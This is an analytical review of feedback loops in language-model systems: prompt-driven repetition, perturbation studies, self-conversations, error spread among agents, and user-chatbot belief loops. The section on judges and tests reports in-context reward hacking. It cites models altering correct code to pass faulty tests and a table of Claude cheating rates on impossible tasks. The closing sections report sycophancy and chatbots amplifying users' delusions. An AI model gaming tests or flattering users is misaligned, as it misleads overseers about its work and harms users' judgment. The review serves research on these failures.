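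### Repeated changes to a program

With programs, researchers can detect repetition without an embedding by checking whether each program exactly matches an earlier one. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly modify short programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. They also recorded each program's skeleton, which is its structure without details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

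The experiment consisted of 150 chains of 300 changes each, using 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. Many chains ended in short cycles, some of only two programs. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program produced about 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting points. This rules out the explanation that the language had too few programs to explore.

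The wording of the prompt had a large effect that was hard to predict. Over 30 runs, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave similar results, so the difference was not due to chance.

The results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in this comparison, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

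### Pushing a loop off course

Establishing that a loop is stable requires disturbing it, not just observing that it settles. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this in 30-step loops, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. Kaplanski inserted text partway through a run and compared the run's final cluster with that of a twin run without the insertion. The experiments covered loops that append each output to a transcript, loops that replace the old text, and dialogues.

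In append loops, about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation were enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins. Undisturbed twins already ended in different clusters 35 per cent of the time because of random sampling, so the 40 tokens added only about 15 percentage points. With 400 tokens, the rate of disagreement reached about 67 per cent, 32 points above that baseline. If the response were linear, 400 tokens would have added about 150 points, which is impossible, so these doses are well outside any linear range.

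Many of the disturbed runs later returned to their starting cluster, so Kaplanski used two stricter measures. Both count only runs that the insertion moved to another cluster immediately. The first counts those that were still outside their starting cluster at the end, and the second counts those that were still in the cluster to which the insertion had moved them. The results depended heavily on how much of the transcript the loop kept.

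| Result at the end of the run | Loop keeps the last 12,000 characters | Loop keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Still outside the starting cluster | about 36% at 400 tokens | about 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
| Still in the new cluster | about 16% at 5 to 400 tokens | about 50% at 1,500 tokens |

When memory was limited, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the context before the final measurement, which partly explains why the loop appeared to recover.

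Replace loops looked much more fragile, with nearly every insertion changing the final cluster, but in these runs the inserted text became the next state. When the model read the insertion once and the loop kept only the model's reply, between 12 and 32 per cent of insertions changed the final cluster. The lasting changes after overwriting still suggest that these loops have several places to settle, because a loop with only one would eventually return to it even from a completely new text.

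Longer runs can also change the conclusion. In the loops that kept everything, the share of runs still in their new cluster at step 30 fell from 51 to 32 per cent when the insertion grew from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, which suggested that larger insertions were less effective. After another 50 steps, this drop had shrunk by 73 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The drop was mostly a result of stopping at step 30 rather than a structural feature of the loop.

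### Does the test measure the model or the loop?

Researchers often mistake convergence in these experiments for a property of the model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, reports making this mistake for four months. The experiment used a ring of tokens, often with 96 cells. In each sweep, the model visited every cell in random order and replaced its token with one drawn to fit the neighbouring tokens.

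To measure how disturbances spread, Vera Zúñiga ran two copies of the ring that differed in one token, using the same random numbers and the same order of visits for both. Without the changed token, the copies would have stayed identical, so every later difference came from the disturbance. This removes the kind of chance disagreement that reached 35 per cent in Kaplanski's loops. The method requires control over the random numbers used for sampling, which users of commercial models often lack.

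Below a temperature (the setting for how random the sampling is) of about 0.44, disturbances abruptly stopped spreading because the ring had filled up with copies of one token. The change looked like a phase transition, and Vera Zúñiga measured its position to within 0.005. At very low temperature, 81 of the 96 cells contained a line break. Adding one marker for the start of a text cut the share of the most common token from 74 to 24 per cent, and widening the window from two neighbours on each side to three largely removed the effect.

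Vera Zúñiga proposes a two-part test in which a researcher changes the loop while keeping the model fixed, then does the reverse. A quantity that responds to only one of these changes belongs to whichever part was changed. After comparing 19 models, the paper attributes the transition to the loop on this basis. This seems slightly too strong, because GPT-2 Medium did not fill the same ring with one token. This freezing apparently requires a particular combination of loop and model.

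Other measurements did depend on the model. Vera Zúñiga tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at successive stages of its training, keeping the ring fixed. After 256 training steps, each sweep multiplied a small disturbance by about 0.98, so it died away. After 512 steps this factor, the loop gain, had risen above 1 to 1.07, and after 1,000 steps it was 1.21.

Even so, the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary text generation. When Vera Zúñiga changed a token during generation, the error persisted in all 96 trials across three models. The ring goes back and replaces tokens in every sweep, which ordinary generation never does.

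The same test helps to interpret the rewriting experiments. Wang and colleagues found the two-step paraphrasing cycle in every model they tested, and it continued when different models took turns. This suggests that the cycle comes mainly from the task, although its strength depends on the model. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls the type of behaviour. But Tacheny changed only the instruction, so the experiment can't show that the model is unimportant, and Gurkan and colleagues found large differences between models.

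In deployed agents, the loop also includes the surrounding software, or harness. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another. Six leading models using the first harness differed by only 4.9 percentage points. A rate of convergence measured in one harness is therefore unlikely to hold in another, although these results measure success rather than stability.

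### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, describes a test in which two copies of the model talked to each other with almost no instructions. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with emojis or near-empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

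Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. A researcher who set up such conversations recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that essentially all of them followed the same course.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe a possible explanation in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. The loop gain would then be above 1, and the tone would intensify until the language could hardly become more extreme. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but these reports include no measurement of the gain.

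When Anthropic allowed the copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and gratitude but before the final stage of spiritual language. In automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, about 13 per cent of interactions still reached that stage within 50 turns. This is better evidence of attraction than the free conversations, where the copies had nothing else to do.

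Later models drift towards other themes. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic test, lists the most common topic in 200 such conversations for each of several models. The conversation itself was the most common topic for Claude Haiku 4.5, in about half of the cases. Consciousness was still the most common for Claude Opus 4, but in only about 35 per cent. This need not contradict the 2025 report, which counted any conversation that touched on the subject. *Section 7* of the same summary gives uncertainty as the most common theme for Claude Mythos Preview, at 50 per cent, and adds that 55 per cent of its conversations ended in coherent loops of self-commentary. Anthropic had seen the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude models besides Opus 4, and outside these free conversations, but the later figures suggest that not every Claude model reaches it.

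Ko and Geiping had pairs of different models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and compared these debates with ones in which a model debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners' replies towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. The models therefore influenced each other unequally, as did the feed and the viewer's interest.

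Their main score for whether each model has its own end region is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat values above 1 as evidence of separation. But the squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both, so the score is always above 1. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. Better evidence is that repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions, and that the models still drifted apart in debates without assigned sides.

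### Feedback from judges and tests

Many agents receive a score or a test result along with their own earlier text. The loop then pushes the text towards whatever improves that result. This can lead a model to exploit flaws in its feedback without any change to its weights, a failure that researchers in 2024 began to call in-context reward hacking.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model both to revise college application essays and to judge them. They started with 23 human-written essays and ran five rounds of revision under four conditions. Three human annotators scored each version using the same criteria as the model. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, so the loop would have appeared to be settling to an operator who watched only those scores, but the human scores fell in the last round.

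A separate copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the error came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also not statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. In control terms, the judge was a sensor that drifted together with the quantity it was supposed to measure, and giving it a different history from the writer's largely stopped this. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the scores humans gave its output rose towards the end.

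A loop can also improve what it measures while damaging something else. Pan and colleagues describe another 2024 experiment, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more toxic as engagement rose, although the engagement came from simulated users.

Coding agents often get feedback from software tests, which can be wrong. In experiments described in *COBALT* (2026), models received incorrect test results and could change only their own code. Even recent models often altered correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Additional training on such cases reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Stability does not prevent this, because a loop that reliably follows its feedback will also follow a wrong test.

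Agents with wider access can also exploit the test. Anthropic's system card reports trials with essentially impossible coding tasks, such as ones with an undisclosed bug in the test. A classifier checked whether the agent had cheated, for instance by writing code that just output the expected answers.

| Model | Cheating rate, ordinary prompt | Cheating rate, prompt asking for a genuine solution |
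|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |

The two newer models had the same rate with the ordinary prompt but responded differently to the added instruction, a difference that a measurement with one prompt would have missed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to tasks with several steps and tools, and examines whether making the environment harder to exploit reduces cheating.

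### Estimating a local rate

Linear analysis can still help when a loop has a measurable property that changes gradually. For example, Gurkan and colleagues mention that Perez et al. scored each text in chains of rewritten texts for a property such as toxicity or positivity, then fitted a straight line to predict the final score from the initial one.

This line has a simple interpretation if the score follows the cooking feed's rule, x(next) = c + g·x(now). With x* as the equilibrium, n rounds give

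x(final) = x* + gⁿ · (x(start) − x*).

The slope of the fitted line after n rewrites is then gⁿ. Suppose that after five rewrites the line is 6.7 + 0.33 times the initial score. The equilibrium is 6.7/0.67 = 10, and g is the fifth root of 0.33, or about 0.8. The analyst can test the rule by checking whether the slope after ten rewrites is about 0.11.

After an even number of rounds, a gain of −0.8 gives the same slope as a gain of 0.8, so an analyst could mistake a shrinking oscillation for smooth decay. Scoring errors also flatten the line, which makes the loop appear to converge faster than it does. If they account for a fifth of the variation in initial scores, the slope in the example falls to 0.26 and the estimated gain to 0.77.

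Another approach applies linear analysis to the probabilities of texts. If each text depends only on the one before it, these probabilities follow an exactly linear rule, however complicated the model is. The matrix for that rule would have a row for every possible text, so in practice an analyst has to group texts into clusters.

Suppose there are two clusters, and the loop switches to the other one 90 per cent of the time. The transition matrix is [0.1 0.9; 0.9 0.1], with eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. Every transition matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. The eigenvalue of −0.8 means that the influence of the starting cluster changes sign every round and shrinks by a fifth. If the loop switched every time, it would follow an exact two-step cycle, and this eigenvalue would be −1.

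The clusters may leave out information that affects what the loop does next. In this example, the loop should be in its starting cluster after two rounds 82 per cent of the time. If the observed figure were 95 per cent, the current cluster alone would not be enough to predict the next one, and the eigenvalues would be misleading. This is a particular risk in append loops, where text from many rounds ago can still affect the next reply.

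Any rate estimated in these ways applies to one model with one prompt, update rule and set of sampling settings, and to one way of measuring distance. In Vera Zúñiga's ring, changing only the temperature and the number of neighbours moved the growth of a small disturbance from about 13 to 123 per cent per sweep. Switching among ten models had a much smaller effect, and the models' ranking changed from run to run. A developer who wants to know whether a deployed agent will return to its course after a disturbance therefore has to disturb it while it runs with its actual prompt, tools and memory limit, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

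## Do linear growth rates predict errors in groups of AI agents?

Unlike a conversation, a group of agents has an obvious number to serve as its state, the share of agents that have accepted a particular error. An analyst can write a linear rule for how that share changes and use the rule's spectral radius to predict whether the error will spread. Two studies from 2026 compared criteria of this kind with the behaviour of real agents. Nearly any group would meet the criterion in one study, and the criterion in the other ranked the groups in the reverse of the order observed.

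### From one agent to the next

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a group in which each agent reads the messages of certain others. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. In each round, an agent without the error may pick it up from any agent it reads that has it, with probability β each time. An agent with the error drops it with probability δ. If the attempts are independent, the probability that none succeeds is a product, and

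sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents that i reads.

Early on, every s is small, so products of two of them are negligible. The bracket then becomes β times the sum of the sⱼ, and the rule becomes linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t).

The matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If its spectral radius is ρ(A), the whole matrix has spectral radius 1 − δ + βρ(A), which exceeds 1 when

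βρ(A) > δ.

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If four agents exchange messages only with a fifth, the hub, ρ(A) is 2 and the predicted factor is 0.9 per round, so the error dies out. If all five exchange messages with one another, ρ(A) is 4 and the factor is 1.1, so the error spreads. In such a case, a developer could use the criterion to decide which links to remove.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each pattern of links. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it once it appeared in the agent's output. The spectral radii below follow from their definitions of the graphs.

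| Who reads whom | β | δ | ρ(A) | Predicted factor per round | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four others, both ways | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.98, or 1.83 to 2.45 | 0.82 |

The full nonlinear model follows the measured curves closely, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0045. This gives the model only limited support, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match just four averaged points. The fits also start with adoption spread evenly over all five agents, although the codeword started in one place.

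### A condition that is hard to fail

When δ is nearly zero, the criterion in effect tests only whether the graph contains a loop, a closed path along which a message can return to its sender. Any graph of this kind with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with δ at 0.025, the group meets the condition whenever β exceeds 0.025. The smallest β in the table is 15 times that.

The experiment's design probably pushed δ towards zero. Agents might drop a wrong date, but nothing in their task contradicts a meaningless codeword, so they had no reason to drop it. Also, when all five agents adopted the codeword before the last round, Xie and colleagues recorded them as keeping it for the rest of the trial.

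Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to two agent frameworks, with and without a filter that checks claims before passing them on. Without the filter, βρ(A) exceeded δ by 0.65 in one framework and 0.68 in the other, and the error eventually reached 80 and 76 per cent of agents. With the strictest filter, the margins fell to 0.07 and 0.15, and the final shares to 4 and 8 per cent. All of these groups meet the condition for growth, but the size of the margin was more informative than its sign, since an error that grows by 7 per cent a round takes ten rounds to double. However, they estimated β from the same curves that the margin is meant to explain, so the margin summarises those runs and does not yet predict new ones. They describe their risk ratio, βρ(A)/δ, as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor.

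In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three agents judge each other's answers and measured how far each judge shifted another agent's preferred way of reasoning. The matrix of these shifts has only positive entries, with 1s on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. Its spectral radius therefore exceeds 1, the threshold for growth, whenever two agents influence each other, however weakly. Liu acknowledges this and proposes using the excess over 1 instead. The radius was 1.402 in the fully connected group and about 1.002 in a chain. The chain's radius nominally indicates growth, although only about 1 per cent of the first agent's influence reached the third.

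### Growth before decay

The codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents in the one-way chain, even though the chain fails Xie and colleagues' criterion. Each agent reads only the one before it, so the graph has no cycles and its spectral radius is zero. Every eigenvalue of the linear rule is therefore 1 − δ = 0.995, which implies that the codeword should slowly disappear.

Over a long enough time, the codeword would die out. The first agent doesn't read any other agent's messages, so it cannot pick up the codeword again after dropping it. Its probability of still using the codeword halves about every 138 rounds, and the other agents' probabilities eventually fall too. But the trials lasted five rounds. In the first round, the expected number of adopters grows from 1 to 0.995 + 0.92 = 1.915, because the first agent keeps the codeword with probability 0.995 and the second acquires it with probability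 0.92.

This is transient growth, a temporary rise in a disturbance that the eigenvalues correctly predict will die out. The pair of retrained models whose error quadrupled before shrinking was a small example. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) explains how repeated eigenvalues can produce it: they add powers of t to the response, which can outweigh the decay for a long time. The chain has five equal eigenvalues, and its response includes a term proportional to t⁴·0.995ᵗ. If the linear rule held for adoption of any size, the total would peak after about 800 rounds at more than 200 million times its starting value. But no probability can exceed 1, so adoption in the chain saturates instead.

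Transient growth does not require equal eigenvalues. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) connects it to a wider class of matrices, the non-normal ones, for which AAᵀ differs from AᵀA (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged). A network can be non-normal only if some of its influence is one-way or unequal. According to *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* (2024), non-normality by one common measure is greatest in directed graphs without cycles. Ordinary pipelines, in which a planner instructs a coder and the coder hands over to a reviewer, have this structure, so the spectral radius is least informative for one of the most common ways of arranging agents.

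A different number indicates whether an initial rise is possible. For continuous loops, *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) uses reactivity, the fastest rate at which any small disturbance can initially grow. For loops that move in steps, the counterpart is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which one step can lengthen a vector. For the chain, it is about 1.84. If it were below 1, the rule would be a contraction, and no disturbance could grow even temporarily.

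### Growth that stops after one round

A high growth rate can also lead to a wrong prediction, because a group of agents is small and its members differ. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave six copies of grok-4.3 made-up questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One agent then sent its neighbours a false answer with a stated reliability of 0.80.

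In the first round, the false answer spread to an average of 0.667 neighbours when each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when each had four, and 1.667 when each had five. The average share of the other five agents that ever adopted it was 0.200, 0.333 and 0.333 respectively, although an epidemiologist would read the two first-round figures above one as the start of an outbreak. When all the agents were connected to each other, no more of them adopted the answer after the first round.

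The stated reliabilities explain all of these numbers. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, so only the two agents with sources at 0.74 and 0.78 could be persuaded. A third of the neighbours therefore adopted the false answer, however many there were, and it stopped spreading once both persuadable agents had heard it. The average growth rate is based on the assumption that each message has an independent chance of persuading its recipient. If susceptibility is instead a lasting trait of particular agents, the first round persuades the susceptible ones and leaves none for later rounds.

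Chance also makes the threshold less sharp. Niu and colleagues simulated groups of 32 agents in which each additional link added exposure, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents passed on the error. In the examples below, β and δ correspond roughly to the exposure and correction rates in their model. Their "invasion factor" is the spectral radius of the matrix that maps one generation of errors to the next.

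| Invasion factor | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2.40 | 58.4% |

Outbreaks become more common as the invasion factor rises, without an abrupt change at 1. Adding links between agents does not change the factor if each agent's messages are assumed to have a fixed total influence, divided among its readers. In simulations that made this assumption and held the factor at 1.2, the outbreak rate still varied from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent with the number of links.

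### A ranking that came out backwards

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, wanted to know before running a group of agents how its communication graph would affect errors. They had copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, update a number, a letter and a level through 12 steps of fixed rules. They compared three arrangements in 100 trials each:

- In the chain, 12 agents each carry out one step and hand the result on.
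- In the star, four agents propose a result at every step and a judge decides.
- In the mesh, four agents propose a result, read each other's proposals, revise their own and vote.

Their diagnostic starts from a matrix P that records who passes information to whom, scaled so that each agent's outgoing links sum to 1. From it they calculate

M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹ = I + 0.9P + 0.81P² + …,

which adds up influence along paths of every length and discounts longer ones. An eigenvalue λ of P becomes 1/(1 − 0.9λ) in M. The star and the mesh have λ = 1, which gives M a spectral radius of 10. In the chain, as in the previous one-way chain, every eigenvalue of P is zero, so M has a spectral radius of only 1.

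| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of M | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean cumulative error in the number | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Condition number of M | 9.95 | 13.00 | 28.61 |
| Mean change in the final number after a shift of 15 in the input | 238 | 247 | 444 |

The chain should have been the safest arrangement, but it had by far the largest error. Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1 between spectral radius and error. The correct value is −0.87 because the star and the mesh are tied, but as Parks and Alharthi acknowledge, a rank correlation over three cases can't establish much.

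The condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least that M can stretch a vector, did better. It ranked the three arrangements in exactly the order of their measured sensitivity to a changed input, though a random ordering would do so one time in six. The star's sensitivity stands out clearly, but the gap between chain and mesh is only about a third of its standard error, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse them. The sensitivity score may also measure chance as much as the disturbance, because two runs at a temperature of 0.8 will differ even with identical inputs, as Kaplanski's undisturbed twins did. A shift of 15 passed on unchanged would still be 15 at the end, not 238.

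### Small errors passed on undiminished

The difference between spectral radii of 1 and 10 comes largely from how Parks and Alharthi drew the graphs. They drew the chain with a new agent for each of the 12 steps, so it has no loops. They drew the star and the mesh as a single step with links in both directions. If they had drawn all 12 steps of the star and the mesh, those graphs would also have had no loops, and all three spectral radii would have been 1. If they had instead drawn the chain as a single agent that passes the state to itself at every step, its spectral radius would have been 10.

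The quantity that persists from step to step is the task's state, so that is where the pole belongs. If e is the error in the number, a simple model for all three arrangements is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + η(t),

where a is the factor by which the task's rule multiplies an existing error and η is the new error made at that step. The pole is a. If the rule passes errors on undiminished, a is 1 and the pole lies on the unit circle. The feed with a loop gain of 1 behaved in this way, with each holiday's disturbance adding to the last. When the new errors are random and independent, with an average of zero and variance σ², their variances add. After t steps the total has variance tσ², so its typical size grows as the square root of t.

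Linear theory therefore describes how errors accumulate. The arrangements have the same pole but different amounts of noise. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance of each step's new error by four, which halves its standard deviation. The table shows the standard deviation of the accumulated error after 12 steps, in units of σ.

| Pole a | One agent per step | Average of four agents per step |
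|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 19.4 | 9.7 |

Parks and Alharthi give much the same explanation and derive a ratio of 2 between the chain's error and that of the other arrangements. They measured ratios of 1.77 for the star and 1.69 for the mesh, and consider both consistent with 2 given the sampling error. That is reasonable for the star, which is 1.5 standard errors from the prediction, but less so for the mesh, which is 2.1 away. The predicted ratio is the same for every pole (see table), so even a perfect match would not show whether errors persist, fade or grow.

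Shared errors would lower the ratio, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that all four agents make. Copies of one model probably share some errors. By Parks and Alharthi's formula, a correlation of about 0.09 between the agents' errors would account for the star's ratio and 0.13 for the mesh's. But the judge and the vote don't compute averages. A judge can reject three bad proposals and keep the good one, or replace all four with a mistake of its own.

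To correct the ranking, Parks and Alharthi multiply the spectral radius of M by a factor that reflects averaging. They write that the corrected figure puts the chain first for error, but their published values do not support this. The chain's figure remains 1, while the mesh's falls from 10 to 5 and the star's stays at 5 or more. The averaging factor does put the chain first when it is not multiplied by the spectral radius.

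Accumulated small errors also cannot explain how large the errors were. For a pole at 1 and normally distributed noise, a cumulative error of 2,094 over 12 steps would require new errors with a standard deviation of about 90 at each step. When applied correctly, the task's rules bring the number into a range from about 34 to 116 and keep it there, so the typical new error would have to be larger than the width of that range.

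Larger errors could come from the rules themselves. If the number is below 70, the next step multiplies it by 1.25 and adds twice the level. Otherwise, it multiplies the number by 0.75 and subtracts twice the level. At level 5, 69.9 becomes about 97 and 70.1 becomes about 43, so an error of 0.2 grows to about 55 in a single step. Parks and Alharthi's derivation assumes that the rule never enlarges an error, which is false both below 70 and at the threshold. Gross mistakes by a small model, such as applying the wrong rule, would add to these errors. Noise at a pole near 1 is therefore a good explanation for why the chain did worse than the others, but not for the size of the errors in any of them.

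### An assumed threshold

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, combines spreading and newly made errors in one equation. If H lists each agent's share of false claims, then

H(t+1) = P·H(t) + ε(t),

where P now contains the strength with which agents adopt each other's claims and ε contains new false claims and other random changes. Jamshidi concludes that false claims die down when the spectral radius of P is below 1 and multiply when it is above 1. This threshold follows from having written a linear equation. The experiments did not locate it.

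In the experiments, six agents built on three models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while some agents or the checking step were corrupted. Jamshidi reports a "reproduction number" for these groups, which is the average of the row sums of P, and again treats 1 as the boundary. The average row sum can be on the opposite side of 1 from the spectral radius. For example, if a hub and each of four other agents adopt each other's claims with strength 0.55, the average row sum is 0.88 but the spectral radius is 1.1. One of the tested networks was of a type that has such hubs.

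Measured false claims also increased below the supposed boundary. Agents connected in a ring had a reproduction number of 0.86, yet their share of false claims rose by 18 per cent between the first and last rounds. The equation allows for an increase, because errors in a stable loop that receives new ones every round accumulate until the losses balance the additions. The size of the increase is harder to reconcile with the equation. If a group started with no false claims and gained the same number of new ones each round, a factor of 0.86 would produce a 3.8-fold increase between the first and fifth rounds. A rise of 18 per cent would correspond to a factor of about 0.15.

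Other values of the reproduction number make it doubtful that it measures spread from agent to agent. Jamshidi gives 0.34 for a single model alone, which has no other agent to infect. For uncorrupted groups without a defence, one table lists 0.34 and another 0.04. The number also rises with the length of the run, from 0.78 for one round to 1.32 for ten, whereas a fixed matrix P would give the same value for any length.

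Jamshidi further states that below the threshold, the size of H after t rounds is at most ρ(P)ᵗ times its initial size. Transient growth makes this false in general. In a one-way chain where agents pass on claims but don't retain them, ρ(P) is zero, so the bound implies that every false claim vanishes after one round. But a claim that starts with the first of five agents takes five rounds to leave the chain. To measure the threshold, a researcher would have to estimate P from records of which agents copied which claims, in some groups with a spectral radius below 1 and others with one above 1. The researcher would then have to check in separate runs whether false claims behave differently in the two kinds of group.

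## What happens when users are part of the loop?

A person who talks to a chatbot every evening brings knowledge from outside the conversation, such as other people's advice. That knowledge can keep the feedback loop between person and chatbot stable even if it doesn't keep the person's views accurate.

### A user and an assistant

Let x be the strength of a user's belief in a business idea, with zero as neutral. Let p be the user's independent prior, the view that experience and other people's advice would support without the assistant. In each round, the user's view keeps 75 per cent of itself, takes 20 per cent from the assistant's reply and takes 5 per cent from the prior. The assistant is sycophantic, which means that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily, and its reply is 1.2 times the user's view. This gives

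x(t+1) = 0.75x(t) + 0.20 · 1.2x(t) + 0.05p = 0.99x(t) + 0.05p.

The pole is 0.99, so the loop is stable. Its equilibrium is 0.05p/(1 − 0.99) = 5p. A user who starts at p ends up with a belief five times as strong as the independent evidence supports.

If the user has no such prior and keeps 80 per cent of the old view, the pole is 0.80 + 0.24 = 1.04, and the belief doubles about every 18 rounds. After ten rounds, the belief has risen by 38 per cent with the prior and by 48 per cent without it, so the two loops would be hard to tell apart in a short trial.

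More generally, let w be the weight on the assistant, v the weight on the prior and a the assistant's amplification. The user keeps 1 − w − v of the old view, so

pole = 1 − v + w(a − 1)

final view = p / (1 − w(a − 1)/v), if the loop is stable.

The pole depends on the difference between v and w(a − 1), while the final view depends on their ratio, so passing the pole test does not limit the final distortion. If the assistant returned views unchanged (a = 1) and v were 0.01, the pole would again be 0.99, but the user would stay at p. A user who kept none of their previous view each round, and took 80 per cent of the new one from the original assistant and 20 per cent from the prior, would have a pole of 0.96 and still end at 5p.

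With the original weights, the result is very sensitive to a.

| Amplification a | Pole | Final view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | p |
| 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.7p |
| 1.20 | 0.99 | 5p |
| 1.24 | 0.998 | 25p |
| 1.30 | 1.01 | grows without limit |

A real belief would saturate long before it reached 25 times the prior, and the user could then be locked in.

### Does sycophancy amplify views?

An assistant can favour each user's side without amplifying it. If two users lean in opposite directions and the assistant's replies to them differ less than their views do, then a is in effect below 1. The assistant then draws the two users together, even though each reply favours the user who receives it.

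*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found this pattern. In the study, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

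The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less but did not significantly widen it compared with no chat. The likely reason is that even slanted replies contained useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

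This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always lead to runaway beliefs. But it covers only one short conversation per decision, and people may respond differently when they return to the same subject for weeks.

Other experiments found harmful effects but used different comparisons. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the comparison group in one type of experiment read replies from a model instructed to be critical but polite. The difference might come partly from the critical model encouraging repair. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity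 and overconfidence* covers four political topics and 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, it found no effect of standard models on attitudes, though models made explicitly more or less sycophantic sometimes shifted them.

### Delusional conversations

Some chatbots amplify what users tell them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. They often rephrased an idea, extended it and told the user it had major implications. In the linear model, a is above 1 for such replies.

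*Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposed that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs. Its test used simulated users in ten-turn conversations, so it could show how the chatbot adapts to expressed paranoia but not how real people respond.

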